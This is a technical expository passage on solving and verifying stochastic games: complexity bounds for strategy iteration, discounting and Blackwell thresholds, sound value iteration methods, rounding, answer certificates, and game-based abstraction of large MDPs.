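A computer that takes a billion steps a second needs about 37 years for $2^{60}$ steps, so none of these bounds guarantees an answer for 1,024 states in a practical time. The quasi-polynomial algorithm's bound becomes smaller than that of the deterministic algorithm from April only at 65,536 states, and smaller than that of Random-Action-Removal only at around 27 million.

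The real constants are much larger. Soleymani and Farina's bound on the number of boosting rounds contains a factor of $130^k$, where $k$ is 55 for 1,024 states, and that factor alone is about $2^{386}$. The algorithm also calls itself on 512 states, 256 states and so on, and the factors for all ten levels multiply to about $2^{2310}$, far more steps than trying every strategy would take. The algorithm would actually do much of this work, because each round of boosting makes 129 further calls. The analysis also counts every arithmetic operation as one step, although the numbers may need thousands of digits to separate a value from the threshold.

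Strategy iteration remains the better practical choice, since its worst cases are rare and each of its steps is cheap.

### What a polynomial-time algorithm would need

In November 2026 Chen and colleagues still listed a polynomial-time algorithm as an open problem. A lower bound from October limits one approach, which is to search for a fixed point of a monotone function on a grid by evaluating the function, with no other information about it. Soleymani and Farina cite the proof, which is by Chen, Li and Yannakakis with Ruiquan Gao and Aviad Rubinstein. If the grid has $N$ points along each of $d$ axes, any such algorithm needs at least $(\log N)^{\Omega(\log d)}$ evaluations in the worst case. No polynomial in $d$ and $\log N$ bounds this number. The result holds even for randomized algorithms and functions with only one fixed point.

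The right-hand side of the optimality equations is monotone, but a solver that used only this fact could not run in polynomial time. The right-hand side also never increases distances, and with this property $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ evaluations are enough. The remaining difficulty is deciding where to evaluate, which the lower bound for monotone maps does not cover. That bound also does not apply to a solver that reads the game's graph, as strategy iteration does when it computes a best response.

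## Why does a fixed discount factor make the problem easier?

With a discount factor, rewards count for less the later they arrive, so the distant future can change a value only a little. If the factor stays the same as games grow, strategy iteration finds optimal strategies in a number of rounds polynomial in the numbers of states and moves. However, a discounted guarantee hardly covers late failures, and a factor close enough to 1 to cover them can make the game hard again.

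### One solution to the equations

Let each move $a$ earn the agent a reward $w(a)$ and lead to state $t$ with probability $p(a,t)$. The payoff is $(1-\lambda)\sum_i\lambda^i w_i$, as in the reductions above, and the optimality equations are

$$x(s)=\max_a\text{ or }\min_a\Bigl[(1-\lambda)\,w(a)+\lambda\sum_t p(a,t)\,x(t)\Bigr],$$

with the maximum at the agent's states and the minimum at the environment's.

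These equations have exactly one solution. Their right-hand side is a contraction, as it was for the leaky games of the previous section. Applying it to two lists of numbers multiplies the largest difference between them by at most $\lambda$, because the rewards are the same for both and cancel. Applying it to a solution leaves the solution unchanged, so the largest difference $D$ between two solutions satisfies $D\le\lambda D$. Since $\lambda<1$, $D$ must be 0. A solution exists because repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting list converges to one.

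In the gate game, let the goal pay 1 per step forever and everything else pay 0. Reaching the goal after $k$ moves is worth $\lambda^k$. The safe route takes two moves, so it is worth $\lambda^2/2$. If the start were worth more than that, its value would have to come from the gate. But the gate is worth at most $\lambda$ times the start, so the start would be worth at most $\lambda^2$ times itself, which is impossible. The start's only possible value is therefore $\lambda^2/2$, or 0.490 for $\lambda=0.99$.

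The agent can now also find an optimal strategy from the values by picking a best move in every state. Without discounting, this rule allowed the endless walk to the gate, but now each trip round the loop reduces the agent's payoff.

### Strongly polynomial time

When $\lambda=0.99$, the error shrinks by a factor of a million after 1,375 updates. That may not be enough to tell which of two moves is better when their values are nearly equal. If the values differ by $2^{-100}$, a solver may need about 6,900 updates, and for $2^{-1000}$ about 69,000. Such small gaps can arise when rewards or probabilities have many digits, so the running time depends on how many digits these numbers have as well as on the size of the game.

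An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations it performs is at most a polynomial in the numbers of states and moves alone. *The Simple Strategy-Iteration Method is Strongly Polynomial* (Mei, Sun and Ye, 2026) points out that this bound also must not depend on how close the discount factor $\lambda$ is to 1, unless $\lambda$ is fixed in advance.

Yinyu Ye proved that strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for MDPs with a fixed factor. For $n$ states and $m$ moves, his bound on the number of rounds is of the order of $\frac{mn}{1-\lambda}\ln\frac{n}{1-\lambda}$. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, removed the factor $n$ and proved the same bound for two players:

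$$O\!\left(\frac{m}{1-\lambda}\ln\frac{n}{1-\lambda}\right).$$

The extension was a surprise, because Ye's proof relied on the linear program for an MDP and nobody knows a linear program of reasonable size for the two-player case. Hansen and colleagues instead compared the values of strategies directly.

For 100 states, 300 moves and $\lambda=0.99$, the formula gives $30{,}000\times\ln 10{,}000$, or about 276,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Each round requires computing the environment's best response, which a solver can also do in strongly polynomial time.

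### How moves drop out

The proof covers the version of strategy iteration that switches every agent state to its best move in each round. It shows that after a limited number of rounds, this version permanently stops using some bad move.

The loss of a move is how much value the agent gives up by playing it once and playing optimally afterwards. Optimal moves have loss 0. The shortfall of a strategy at a state is the state's true value minus the value the strategy guarantees there.

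Suppose the worst move in the current strategy has loss $L$. The agent gives up at most $L$ per move, and the weights $1,\lambda,\lambda^2,\dots$ add up to $1/(1-\lambda)$, so the shortfall is at most $L/(1-\lambda)$ everywhere. Each round multiplies the largest shortfall by at most $\lambda$, because the new strategy does at least as well as one update of the old values. After $K$ rounds the shortfall is at most $\lambda^K L/(1-\lambda)$, which is below $L$ once $\lambda^K<1-\lambda$. Any strategy that uses the bad move has a shortfall of at least $L$ at that state, even if all its other moves are optimal, so no strategy from then on can use that move.

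With $\lambda=0.99$, this takes $K=459$ rounds. The example has 300 moves, and at least one move in each of its 100 states is optimal. At most 200 moves can therefore drop out, so strategy iteration stops within $200\times459=91{,}800$ rounds.

Hansen and colleagues added up the shortfalls of all states instead of taking the largest, which put $n$ inside the logarithm. *Algorithms for Linear Equations with Min and Max Operators* (Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) removes the $n$ by measuring the largest loss, much as above. Its bound is on the order of $\frac{m}{1-\lambda}\ln\frac1{1-\lambda}$, which halves the example's figure to about 138,000.

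### When the factor is close to 1

Both bounds grow at least in proportion to $1/(1-\lambda)$. For a parity game with 100 states and priorities up to 10, the translation gives $1/(1-\lambda)=4\times10^{26}$. If the game has 300 moves, the bound of Hansen and colleagues is about $8\times10^{30}$ rounds. An agent that controls 50 of the states, with three moves in each, has only $3^{50}\approx7\times10^{23}$ positional strategies, so this bound is weaker than the obvious one, the number of strategies.

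A better proof could not entirely remove this dependence on $\lambda$. Friedmann's parity games can be converted into discounted games on which strategy iteration takes exponentially many rounds, and Mei and colleagues cite a similar result by Hollanders, Delvenne and Jungers for discounted MDPs. In both cases $\lambda$ approaches 1 as the examples grow.

For some games without discounting, another number can replace $\lambda$. In a stopping game with fixed positional strategies, the probability that play is still going shrinks in the long run by some factor per step. Chatterjee and colleagues take the largest such factor over all pairs of strategies and prove the same bound with it. In the gate game with a 1% leak on the way back, this factor is $\sqrt{0.99}$, about 0.995.

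The long-run factor can be a far better measure than the older one, the probability that play ends within $n$ steps. Suppose a token must pass through 100 states in a row, and at each state a fair coin decides whether it advances or stays. The probability of finishing within 100 steps is $2^{-100}$, but the long-run factor is 1/2. If strategy iteration takes exponentially many rounds on a family of stopping games, the long-run factor must come exponentially close to 1 on that family.

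Mei and colleagues prove a bound that does not depend on $\lambda$ for deterministic forward games, which are discounted games without chance states in which no cycle contains moves of both players. The token may cycle among one player's states, but once it passes to the other player, it cannot return to any state it visited before the pass. Chess and Go fit this description if the rules against repetition are part of the state. The gate game does not, because the loop between the start and the gate contains moves of both players.

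A version of strategy iteration that changes one move at a time needs at most $O(n^6m^4\log^4 n)$ changes on such games, even though it neither checks for nor uses the forward structure. A solver that is given the structure can work backwards through the graph, treating each part as a one-player problem, and needs $O(n^3m^2\log^2 n)$ changes. Post and Ye proved the second bound earlier for MDPs without chance.

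The table shows the bounds for 100 states and 300 moves, ignoring constants and using natural logarithms. The last two rows count single changes of a move, and the others count rounds.

| Bound | $\lambda=0.99$ | $1/(1-\lambda)=4\times10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ye, MDPs only | $3\times10^{7}$ | $8\times10^{32}$ |
| Hansen and colleagues | $3\times10^{5}$ | $8\times10^{30}$ |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | $1\times10^{5}$ | $7\times10^{30}$ |
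| Mei and colleagues, forward games, structure unknown | $4\times10^{24}$ | $4\times10^{24}$ |
| Mei and colleagues, forward games, structure known | $2\times10^{12}$ | $2\times10^{12}$ |

### What discounting does to a safety guarantee

Suppose the agent incurs a loss of 1 at every step after a failure and nothing before it. If we scale the total discounted loss by $1-\lambda$, a failure after $k$ moves gives a loss of $\lambda^k$. The agent can choose either a procedure that fails immediately with probability 1/100 and otherwise never fails, or one that always fails after 1,000 moves. With $\lambda=0.99$, the expected loss is 0.01 for the first and about 0.00004 for the second, so the optimal strategy is to choose the procedure that is certain to fail.

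A discounted guarantee limits early failures. If the expected cost is at most $c$, the probability of failing within $k$ moves is at most $c/\lambda^k$, because each such failure costs at least $\lambda^k$. For $c=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.99$, the probability of failing within 100 moves is at most 0.27%. From 688 moves on, the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the probability of failure.

Discounting is accurate if the system actually stops at random. If an operator retires it with probability 1/100 after each move, the discounted cost is exactly the probability that it fails before being retired. Otherwise, a verifier who cares about failures at any time needs a factor close enough to 1 that the optimal strategy with discounting is also optimal in the long run. In the example with two procedures, the factor must be above 0.9954.

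### How close to 1 is close enough?

A strategy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. The Blackwell threshold of a game is the smallest number such that every strategy optimal for a discount factor above it is Blackwell optimal. David Blackwell studied such strategies in MDPs in 1962.

The threshold is always below 1 because the ranking of positional strategies stops changing once $\lambda$ is close enough to 1. The translation of mean-payoff games with chance also relies on this fact.

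Blackwell optimal strategies also have the best long-run average, but the reverse need not hold. A strategy that fails for certain after ten moves has the same average as one that fails for certain after a million, but the second ranks higher under Blackwell optimality.

Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, gave tighter bounds on the threshold for two-player games than earlier work. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, then tightened most of these bounds. They replace $\lambda$ with the interest rate $\rho=(1-\lambda)/\lambda$, which is near 0 when $\lambda$ is near 1, and look for the smallest positive $\rho$ at which the comparison between two strategies can change.

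It is enough to compare strategies that differ in a single state, because a strategy that no single change improves is optimal. Each comparison has the sign of a polynomial in $\rho$ with whole-number coefficients. If none of these exceeds $H$ in size, the polynomial has no positive root below $1/(2H)$, since for such small $\rho$ its first non-zero term outweighs all the later ones together. Single-state comparisons keep both the degree and the coefficients small, and the result is that the threshold is at most

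$$\frac{B}{B+1},\qquad B=4WM^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor},$$

where $W$ is the largest absolute reward, in whole numbers, and $M$ the common denominator of the probabilities. For four states, fair coins and rewards of at most 2, $B$ is 640. A factor just above 640/641 is therefore enough, whereas the older formula, used to translate mean-payoff games with chance into discounted ones, asked for about $1-2\times10^{-16}$.

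The number $B$ still grows exponentially with $n$, and in some games the threshold is that close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct an MDP that can be read as a safety problem if the signs of the rewards are reversed. The agent can stay where it is and get reward 0, or take a gamble and get reward 1. If the $n-1$ coin flips after the gamble all come up heads, a disaster follows, with reward $-1$ at every step forever. Any tails brings the agent back to the start.

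With $n=20$, the disaster happens after 19 heads in a row, which takes about a million tosses on average. An agent that keeps gambling is certain to reach it eventually, yet gambling is optimal for every discount factor up to about 0.999998. Each additional state roughly doubles the value of $1/(1-\lambda)$ at which gambling stops being optimal.

In games without chance states, the discount factor $\lambda$ need not be as close to 1. If only the long-run average matters, $1/(1-\lambda)$ need not exceed about $4W\binom{n+1}{3}$, or 667,000 for 100 states and rewards of at most 1. For Blackwell optimality, the number of digits in $1/(1-\lambda)$ grows at most like $\sqrt n\ln n$ if the rewards are small, and in some games at least like $(n\ln n)^{1/3}$. Gaubert and two colleagues based one of their bounds on a 1995 theorem whose printed statement left out a necessary condition. Allamigeon and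 colleagues, a group that includes all three, restored the condition. The corrected bound is still useful for games without chance states but adds nothing for games with them.

Gaubert and colleagues concluded in 2025 that their thresholds did not give a quasi-polynomial algorithm for Blackwell optimal strategies, because the running time of the known methods grew with $1/(1-\lambda)$ itself. The running time of Soleymani and Farina's algorithm depends on $1/(1-\lambda)$ only through its logarithm. Since the logarithm of $B$ is polynomial in the size of the game, running their algorithm to sufficient accuracy with a discount factor just above the threshold would find a Blackwell optimal strategy in quasi-polynomial time.

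## How does a solver know that its answer is accurate?

Strategy iteration has to solve an MDP in every round, so most verification tools use a simpler method, value iteration. It starts with a rough guess at the values and repeatedly applies the optimality equations to it. PRISM-games, an extension of the model checker PRISM to games, uses it by default. Value iteration approaches the values but often never reaches them exactly, so a tool has to decide when to stop, and with a careless stopping rule it can return a badly wrong answer.

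### Iterating from below

Value iteration from below starts by assigning 1 to the goal and 0 to every other state. In each round, it replaces every state's number with the maximum, minimum or average of its successors' numbers. After $k$ rounds, a state's number is the probability of reaching the goal within $k$ moves when both players play optimally for that deadline. This number never exceeds the state's value and converges to it as $k$ grows.

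Many tools stop once no estimate changes by more than, say, one millionth in a round. Suppose a token stays where it is with probability 0.98, reaches the goal with probability 0.01 and fails with probability 0.01 at each move. The value is 1/2. The change in round $n$ is $0.01\times0.98^{n-1}$ and the remaining error is $0.5\times0.98^n$, so the error is always 49 times the last change. The tool stops after 457 rounds with an error of about 0.00005.

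The error can be far larger, even with fair coins. Suppose the token must collect twenty heads in a row, any tails sends it back to the start, and one last toss then chooses between goal and failure. The value is again 1/2. In the first round, only the state before the last toss changes, to 1/2. In the second round, only the state before it changes, to 1/4, and so on backwards. In round 20, the only change is $2^{-20}$, which is less than one millionth, so the tool stops while the number at the start is still 0.

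One safe rule is to run enough rounds to guarantee a small error in every game of that size. In *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues (2018) describe such a rule, which runs a number of rounds exponential in the number of states and then rounds off the result. They call it infeasible even for small games. For stopping games, Chatterjee and colleagues recently proved a better bound, which depends on the same long-run factor $\gamma$ as their bound for strategy iteration. If a game has $n$ states and probabilities whose denominators are at most $D$, then on the order of $\frac{n}{1-\gamma}\log(2D)$ rounds bring the numbers so close to the values that the moves that look best under them are optimal. The solver can then find the exact values by solving linear equations. In the earlier example of 100 states in a row with a coin at each, this is about 280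 rounds, ignoring constants, compared with about $10^{34}$ under the older analysis. In the twenty-heads example, however, $\gamma$ is within a millionth of 1, and the bound is tens of millions of rounds.

### Iterating from above

A solver can also bound the error in the game at hand. It applies the same equations to a second sequence, which starts at 0 for failure and 1 for every other state. These numbers never fall below the values. If the upper and lower numbers at a state differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, their midpoint is within $\varepsilon$ of the value. To decide whether the value is at least some threshold, the solver can stop earlier, as soon as the lower number reaches the threshold or the upper number drops below it. If the value equals the threshold, it is possible that neither ever happens.

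With both sequences, the solver does not stop early on the twenty heads. It needs about 29 million rounds to bring the two numbers at the start within one millionth of each other. In the gate game, they never meet:

| Round | Start, from below | Gate, from below | Start, from above | Gate, from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
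| 4 and later | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The upper bounds get stuck at 3/4, the largest solution of the equations, because the start and the gate form an end component and the environment can choose never to take its own exit from it.

Kelmendi and colleagues characterise such components by their exits, the moves that can lead out. The agent's best exit here is the safe route, worth 1/2, and the environment's is to open the gate, worth 3/4. Any number between the two solves the equations, because each player would rather have that number than leave. A missing exit counts as worth 0 for the agent and 1 for the environment. The two sequences always meet if, in every end component apart from the goal and failure, the agent's best exit is worth at least as much as the environment's. In an MDP the environment has no exits, so the agent's best exit would have to be worth 1. If the safe route were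 worth 0.8, the start would be worth 0.8 and the gate 3/4. Both players would then want to leave, and the upper numbers would converge even though the loop is still there.

### Lowering the upper bound to the best exit

Kelmendi and colleagues repair the upper sequence with a step they call deflating. After applying the equations, the solver lowers the upper number of every state in the component to that of the agent's best exit. This is safe because the environment can stay inside the component from each of its own states there, so it can force the agent to either take one of the agent's own exits or stay forever and lose.

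In the gate game, the upper number of the safe route is 1/2 after the first round. The solver lowers the upper numbers of the start and the gate to 1/2 at once, and the lower number of the start reaches 1/2 one round later.

In an MDP, the solver can merge each end component into a single state before it starts. The agent can reach any state in an end component from any other, so they all have the same value. The solver finds the end components in polynomial time, using only the graph.

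In a game, the environment may control which exits the agent can reach. Suppose it controls a hall, from which it sends the token to room A or room B. In each room, the agent can return to the hall or leave, and leaving is worth 0.5 from A and 0.6 from B. The environment always chooses A, so the hall and room A are worth 0.5 and room B is worth 0.6. Merging all three states would wrongly give the hall a value of 0.6. Deflating all three to 0.6 is safe but leaves the hall's upper bound stuck at 0.6. To lower it to 0.5, the solver has to deflate the smaller component consisting of the hall and room A.

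Finding this component depends on A's exit being worth less than B's, but the solver is still computing those values. If the two exits are worth the same and their numbers converge only in the limit, the solver may never be able to determine that they are equal. Kelmendi and colleagues therefore never merge states permanently. In each round, their solver ignores any environment move that is worse than the environment's best move under the current lower numbers, finds the end components of what is left and deflates them. A wrong guess about which moves are worse does no harm, because deflating is safe for every end component. They prove that the two sequences converge to the value, so the solver stops for any $\varepsilon>0$.

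The lower sequence is still ordinary value iteration, so the twenty heads take 29 million rounds, and each additional head doubles that number. If a method needed only polynomially many rounds in the number of states and the digits of accuracy, and each round took polynomial time, it would answer the threshold question in polynomial time. No such method is known, so none of the alternatives below has a polynomial guarantee.

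### Upper bounds that do not need the components

Looking for end components in every round is slow when there are many of them. *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (Phalakarn, Tsai and Hasuo, 2025) avoids this search by requiring every upper bound to come from a path that leads to the goal. Each move has a width, which is the average of the current upper bounds of its possible next states, and a path is as wide as its narrowest move. The agent tries to reach the goal by a wide path, while the environment tries to make the path narrow. The resulting width becomes the starting state's new upper bound. An algorithm much like Dijkstra's method for shortest paths solves this second game.

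In the gate game, walking back and forth never reaches the goal, so it cannot provide a wide path. The environment sends the token back from the gate, so the agent's widest path is the safe route, with width 1/2. The upper number at the start is therefore 1/2 from the first round. The 2020 version first used the lower numbers to fix one player's moves, which made the upper sequence depend on the lower one. The 2025 version does not need this step.

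The proof that the sequences meet starts from the states where the remaining gap between them is largest. If the agent follows its widest path and the environment plays optimally in the original game, the gap at a state is at most the average gap of its successors. So if a state has the largest gap, all its successors must have that gap too. The path eventually reaches the goal, where the gap is 0, so the largest gap is also 0.

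Optimistic value iteration, another alternative, guesses the upper numbers from the lower ones. Once the lower numbers barely change, the solver adds $\varepsilon$ to each and applies the equations once. If no number rises, the guess is at least as high as the values, by the argument about number certificates in an earlier section. If any number rises, the check is inconclusive, and the solver continues from below before trying again. This makes the careless stopping rule safe, because a guess that is too low can never pass the check. In the gate game, the guess $1/2+\varepsilon$ at both states passes. With the twenty heads, the first guess fails, and no guess can pass until the lower numbers are within $\varepsilon$ of 1/2, so the solver still needs tens of millions of rounds.

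### Loops that end slowly

Sound value iteration deals with the slow loops themselves. For each state, the solver computes the probability of having reached the goal within $k$ moves, $\mathrm{reach}_k$, and the probability that the play is still undecided, $\mathrm{stay}_k$. Without players, the value of a state $s$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{reach}_k(s)+\mathrm{stay}_k(s)\,l\ \le\ \mathrm{val}(s)\ \le\ \mathrm{reach}_k(s)+\mathrm{stay}_k(s)\,u,$$

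where $l$ and $u$ are the smallest and largest values of $\mathrm{reach}_k/(1-\mathrm{stay}_k)$ among the undecided states. The upper bound holds because the best an undecided play can do is return to the most valuable state and try again, and the fraction is the sum of the probabilities over all these tries.

For the token that stays put with probability 0.98, one round gives $0.01/(1-0.98)=1/2$ for both $l$ and $u$, so the answer is exact. Azeem and colleagues report that the ordinary two-sided method needs 682 rounds on this example to reach an accuracy of one millionth. The twenty-heads example takes 21 rounds instead of 29 million, because the goal and failure are equally likely from every state. When these odds differ between states, $l$ and $u$ start further apart.

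Quatmann and Katoen introduced the method in 2018 for MDPs without end components, and Azeem and colleagues extended it in 2025 to games that have them. Choices complicate the formula because the best move for reaching the goal within $k$ steps may not be the best for reaching it eventually. The solver therefore limits how far $l$ and $u$ may move in a round, so that they do not pass the point where another move becomes better. On a small game with both players, the extended method needs 2 rounds, compared with 685 for the ordinary method.

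Deflating does not carry over, because the solver stores no separate upper bound for each state to lower. Azeem and colleagues show the problem with an example in which the agent can move between two states with one exit each. The first exit leads to the goal, back to the first state or to failure with probability 1/3 each. The second leads to the goal with probability 0.4, back to the second state with probability 0.2 and to failure with probability 0.4. Taken repeatedly, either exit reaches the goal with probability 1/2. With $u=1$, the first exit looks better in the first round, at 2/3 against 0.6. In the next round its estimate falls to 5/9, so the second looks better, and the solver resets the first state to "certainly undecided". The first exit then looks better again, and the solver keeps switching between the two forever.

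Azeem and colleagues' remedy is a "delay" move, which leaves a state's numbers unchanged whenever an update would raise its upper bound. The solver also searches each component for exits by removing the best exit's state and repeating the search in what remains. They prove that the method reaches any chosen precision $\varepsilon$ and stops. Their prototype needs about as many rounds as the ordinary method overall and fewer on games with slow loops. One slow state can hold back $l$ and $u$ for the whole game, so they also propose computing these bounds only over the states that the token can still reach.

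### Parity objectives

With a parity objective, the lower sequence can also stop short of the value. Suppose those two states of the gate game now have an even priority, so the agent also wins if the token goes back and forth between them forever. The optimality equations stay the same and still allow any number from 1/2 to 3/4 at the start. But the environment now has to open the gate, so the value is 3/4 instead of 1/2, while iterating from below stops at 1/2. The value of a parity game can also lie strictly between the least and greatest solutions of its optimality equations.

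Phalakarn and Hasuo correct both sequences. In each round, their algorithm applies the equations and keeps only the moves that currently look best for each player. It then finds the states from which one of the players wins this smaller game with probability 1. If the agent wins by staying in an end component, the environment must leave, so the algorithm raises the lower numbers there to the value of the environment's best exit. If the environment wins by staying, the algorithm lowers the upper numbers to the value of the agent's best exit. In the changed gate game, this raises the lower numbers to 3/4.

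Phalakarn and Hasuo prove that the algorithm stops with a value within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the true value, but they give no bound on the number of rounds and report no experiments. Each round also requires finding where a player can win a parity game with chance with probability 1, a problem for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. The tool EPMC implements the existing alternative, strategy iteration. In a test that Phalakarn and Hasuo cite, EPMC spent more than half of its running time solving MDPs.

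### How the tools compare

Kelmendi and colleagues added deflating to PRISM-games and compared it with the standard version on games from the tool's case studies and one other model. The table gives times in seconds. The version with simulation runs random plays of the game in which each player chooses the move that looks most promising, and it updates only the states it visits.

| Model | States | Components to deflate | PRISM-games, no guarantee | Deflating | Deflating with simulation | States visited in simulation |
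|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mdsm, property 1 | 62,245 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 17 | 767 |
| mdsm, property 2 | 62,245 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 29 | 407 |
| cdmsn | 1,240 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1,212 |
| cloud, N=5 | 8,842 | 4,421 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1,302 |
| cloud, N=6 | 34,954 | 17,477 | 6 | 59 | 4 | 570 |

The guarantee adds almost no running time when there is one component. On the cloud models, which have thousands, deflating takes over 80% of the time. Simulation solves the larger cloud model in 4 seconds because only 570 of its states matter for the answer. On the mdsm models, it visits about 1% of the states but is still slower, because the models are small enough to build completely. The comparison omits a fourth model because PRISM's preliminary graph analysis already solved it. Five runs on three models are too few to rank the methods, and Kelmendi and colleagues note that these models are hard to scale up.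 They wanted to measure how much time the guarantee adds rather than build a faster solver.

*Playing Games with your PET* (Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2024) describes the Partial Exploration Tool (PET), which also explores only part of a model. Its developers call version 2 the first tool to solve stochastic games both soundly and efficiently for reaching a goal, avoiding bad states and mean payoff. In their tests, it even outperformed tools that give no guarantee. Phalakarn and colleagues report that their widest-path solver does particularly well on games with many end components and clearly beats other tools on one class of benchmarks. Both groups tested their own tools, and the results depend heavily on how many end components the chosen games have.

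### Rounding errors

These proofs all assume exact arithmetic, but solvers usually store numbers with 53 binary digits, so each operation can be wrong by about one part in $10^{16}$. If a play lasts $T$ moves on average and each round adds an error of at most $\delta$, the total error can reach about $\delta T$. For twenty heads in a row, this is about $2\times10^{-10}$, which is harmless. For forty, a play lasts about $2\times10^{12}$ tosses, and the errors could add up to about 0.0002.

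Rounding can also erase small probabilities. Suppose the token stays put with probability $1-2^{-59}$ and otherwise reaches the goal or fails with equal probability. The computer rounds $1-2^{-59}$ to 1, so the upper bound stays at 1 forever, although the true value is 1/2. Sound value iteration also fails here because $\mathrm{stay}_k$ never drops below 1.

A solver can keep its bounds correct by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up in every calculation, which ordinary processors support. The interval between the bounds then always contains the value, but it may stop shrinking before it is narrow enough. Rounding can also lead the solver to pick the wrong end component to deflate. The bounds stay correct even then, because deflating any end component is safe as long as the solver rounds the exit's upper bound up.

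### Checking the answer independently

A bug in the solver can make its answer wrong even if it rounds the bounds in the right direction. To guard against this, the user can ask for a certificate and check it with a much smaller program. The certificate may be a strategy, which the checker tests by solving an MDP, or a list of numbers, which it tests by applying the equations once. The stored numbers are fractions whose denominators are powers of two, so the checker can calculate with them exactly.

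For an upper bound, the checker confirms that applying the equations raises no number, which is enough in any game. The matching test for a lower bound is reliable only in stopping games, so in general the certificate also needs a rank for each state, a whole number that proves that play makes progress towards the goal, much like the numbering in the proof that positional strategies suffice. The goal has number 1 and rank 0. The checker then confirms for every other state with a positive number that:

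- at an agent state, some move leads to a state with at least the same number and a lower rank;
- at an environment state, every move does so;
- at a chance state, the average of the successors' numbers is at least the state's own, and some successor with a positive number has a lower rank.

By the argument in that proof, an agent following the moves that pass reaches the goal with at least the probability written at the starting state.

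For a claim of 1/2 at the start and the gate, the ranks can be 1 for the two chance states, 2 for the start and 3 for the gate. No ranks work for a claim of 3/4 at the start and the gate. From the start, the agent can reach a state with a number of at least 3/4 only by moving to the gate, so the gate would need a lower rank than the start. But the environment can send the token from the gate back to the start, so the start would also need a lower rank than the gate.

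## How can a model too large to solve directly be bounded?

A solver can merge the states of a large model into a few blocks and solve a small game on the blocks instead. The solution gives a lower and an upper bound on the value in the original model. If the bounds are too far apart, the solver splits some of the blocks and tries again.

### State explosion

A state must record everything that affects what can happen next, so a model has a state for each combination of values of its variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million states, and forty give about $10^{12}$. Storing one eight-byte number for each of those $10^{12}$ states takes almost nine terabytes. An algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states can therefore be exponential in the length of the model's description. Verifiers call this the state explosion problem. Dehnert, Gebler and colleagues note in *On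 Abstraction of Probabilistic Systems* that the number of states is often exponential in the number of the model's components.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, use Zeroconf as their test case, a protocol that lets a device joining a local network choose its own address. The device picks an address at random, asks four times whether another device is using it, and keeps it if no device replies. Messages can get lost, so it may end up with an address that is already taken. The model contains the new device and two message channels for every existing device, each with its own clock. With 32 possible addresses, it has 26,121 states for four existing devices and 432,185 for eight.

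A cautious way to shrink a large model is to merge only bisimilar states, which behave identically. This leaves all values unchanged, but *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) notes that the merged model may still be much more detailed than a particular question requires. Game-based abstraction also merges states that behave differently and tracks the resulting error.

### The abstract game

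The method divides an MDP's states into blocks, with the goal in its own block, and defines an abstract game in which a token moves between blocks. At each block, a new player, here called the selector, chooses one of the block's states. The MDP's own player then picks a move available in that state, and chance moves the token to the next block.

Suppose the MDP's player is the agent. Let $P(s,a,B')$ be the total probability that move $a$ in state $s$ leads to some state of block $B'$. The goal block has the number 1, and the bounds for every other block $B$ are the least solutions of

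$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{lower}(B)&=\min_{s\in B}\max_{a}\sum_{B'}P(s,a,B')\,\mathrm{lower}(B'),\\
\mathrm{upper}(B)&=\max_{s\in B}\max_{a}\sum_{B'}P(s,a,B')\,\mathrm{upper}(B').
\end{aligned}$$

The selector works against the agent in the lower bound and with it in the upper bound.

Running value iteration from below on the MDP and the abstract game at the same time shows why the lower bound is correct. Every number outside the goal starts at 0, so at first no block's number exceeds that of any of its states. Each round preserves this order, because a block's new number is the smallest that any of its states would get, computed from numbers no larger than those used in the MDP. The order therefore also holds in the limit. The argument for the upper bound is the same, with the largest number in place of the smallest.

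The lower bound also comes with a strategy for the real model that reaches the goal with at least that probability. In each state, the agent makes the move it would make in the abstract game if the selector had chosen that state.

The game can be much smaller than the MDP even though the selector picks individual states, because states whose moves lead to the same blocks with the same probabilities count as a single option.

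### An example with two rooms

At the start, the agent can take a safe route, which succeeds with probability 0.6, or go through an open gate. Beyond the gate it lands in room A or room B with probability 1/2 each. In either room it can cross a bridge or give up. The bridge holds with probability 0.9 in room A and 0.5 in room B. Going through the gate and crossing the bridge therefore succeeds with probability 0.7, which is better than the safe route, so the value of the start is 0.7.

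If the two rooms are merged into one block, a hostile selector always picks room B. The block is then worth 0.5, so the agent takes the safe route, and the lower bound at the start is 0.6. A friendly selector always picks room A, which gives an upper bound of 0.9. These bounds settle the threshold question for 0.6 and 0.95 but not for 0.65. Splitting the block back into its two rooms leaves the selector no choice, and both bounds become 0.7.

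A simpler abstraction gives the merged block all the moves of both rooms and lets one player choose among them. Maximising gives an upper bound of 0.9, as before. But for a lower bound, the player must minimise over every choice, including the agent's own moves, so it chooses to give up and the bound is 0. In most models the agent has some way to fail, so this lower bound is often useless.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues show the difference on a small MDP in which the probability of reaching the target lies between 15/19 and 18/19, depending on how the player moves. The abstract game bounds the smallest probability between 0.7 and 0.889 and the largest between 0.889 and 1. The plainer abstraction gives only the range 0.7 to 1 for both.

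If the environment makes the MDP's choices, for example because the agent's strategy is fixed, each maximum over moves in the two equations becomes a minimum.

Wachter and Zhang prove in *Best Probabilistic Transformers* that the abstract game is as precise as possible for a given set of blocks. Any sound update rule that stores only one number per block must allow for every state in the block, and the game's equations allow for exactly those states.

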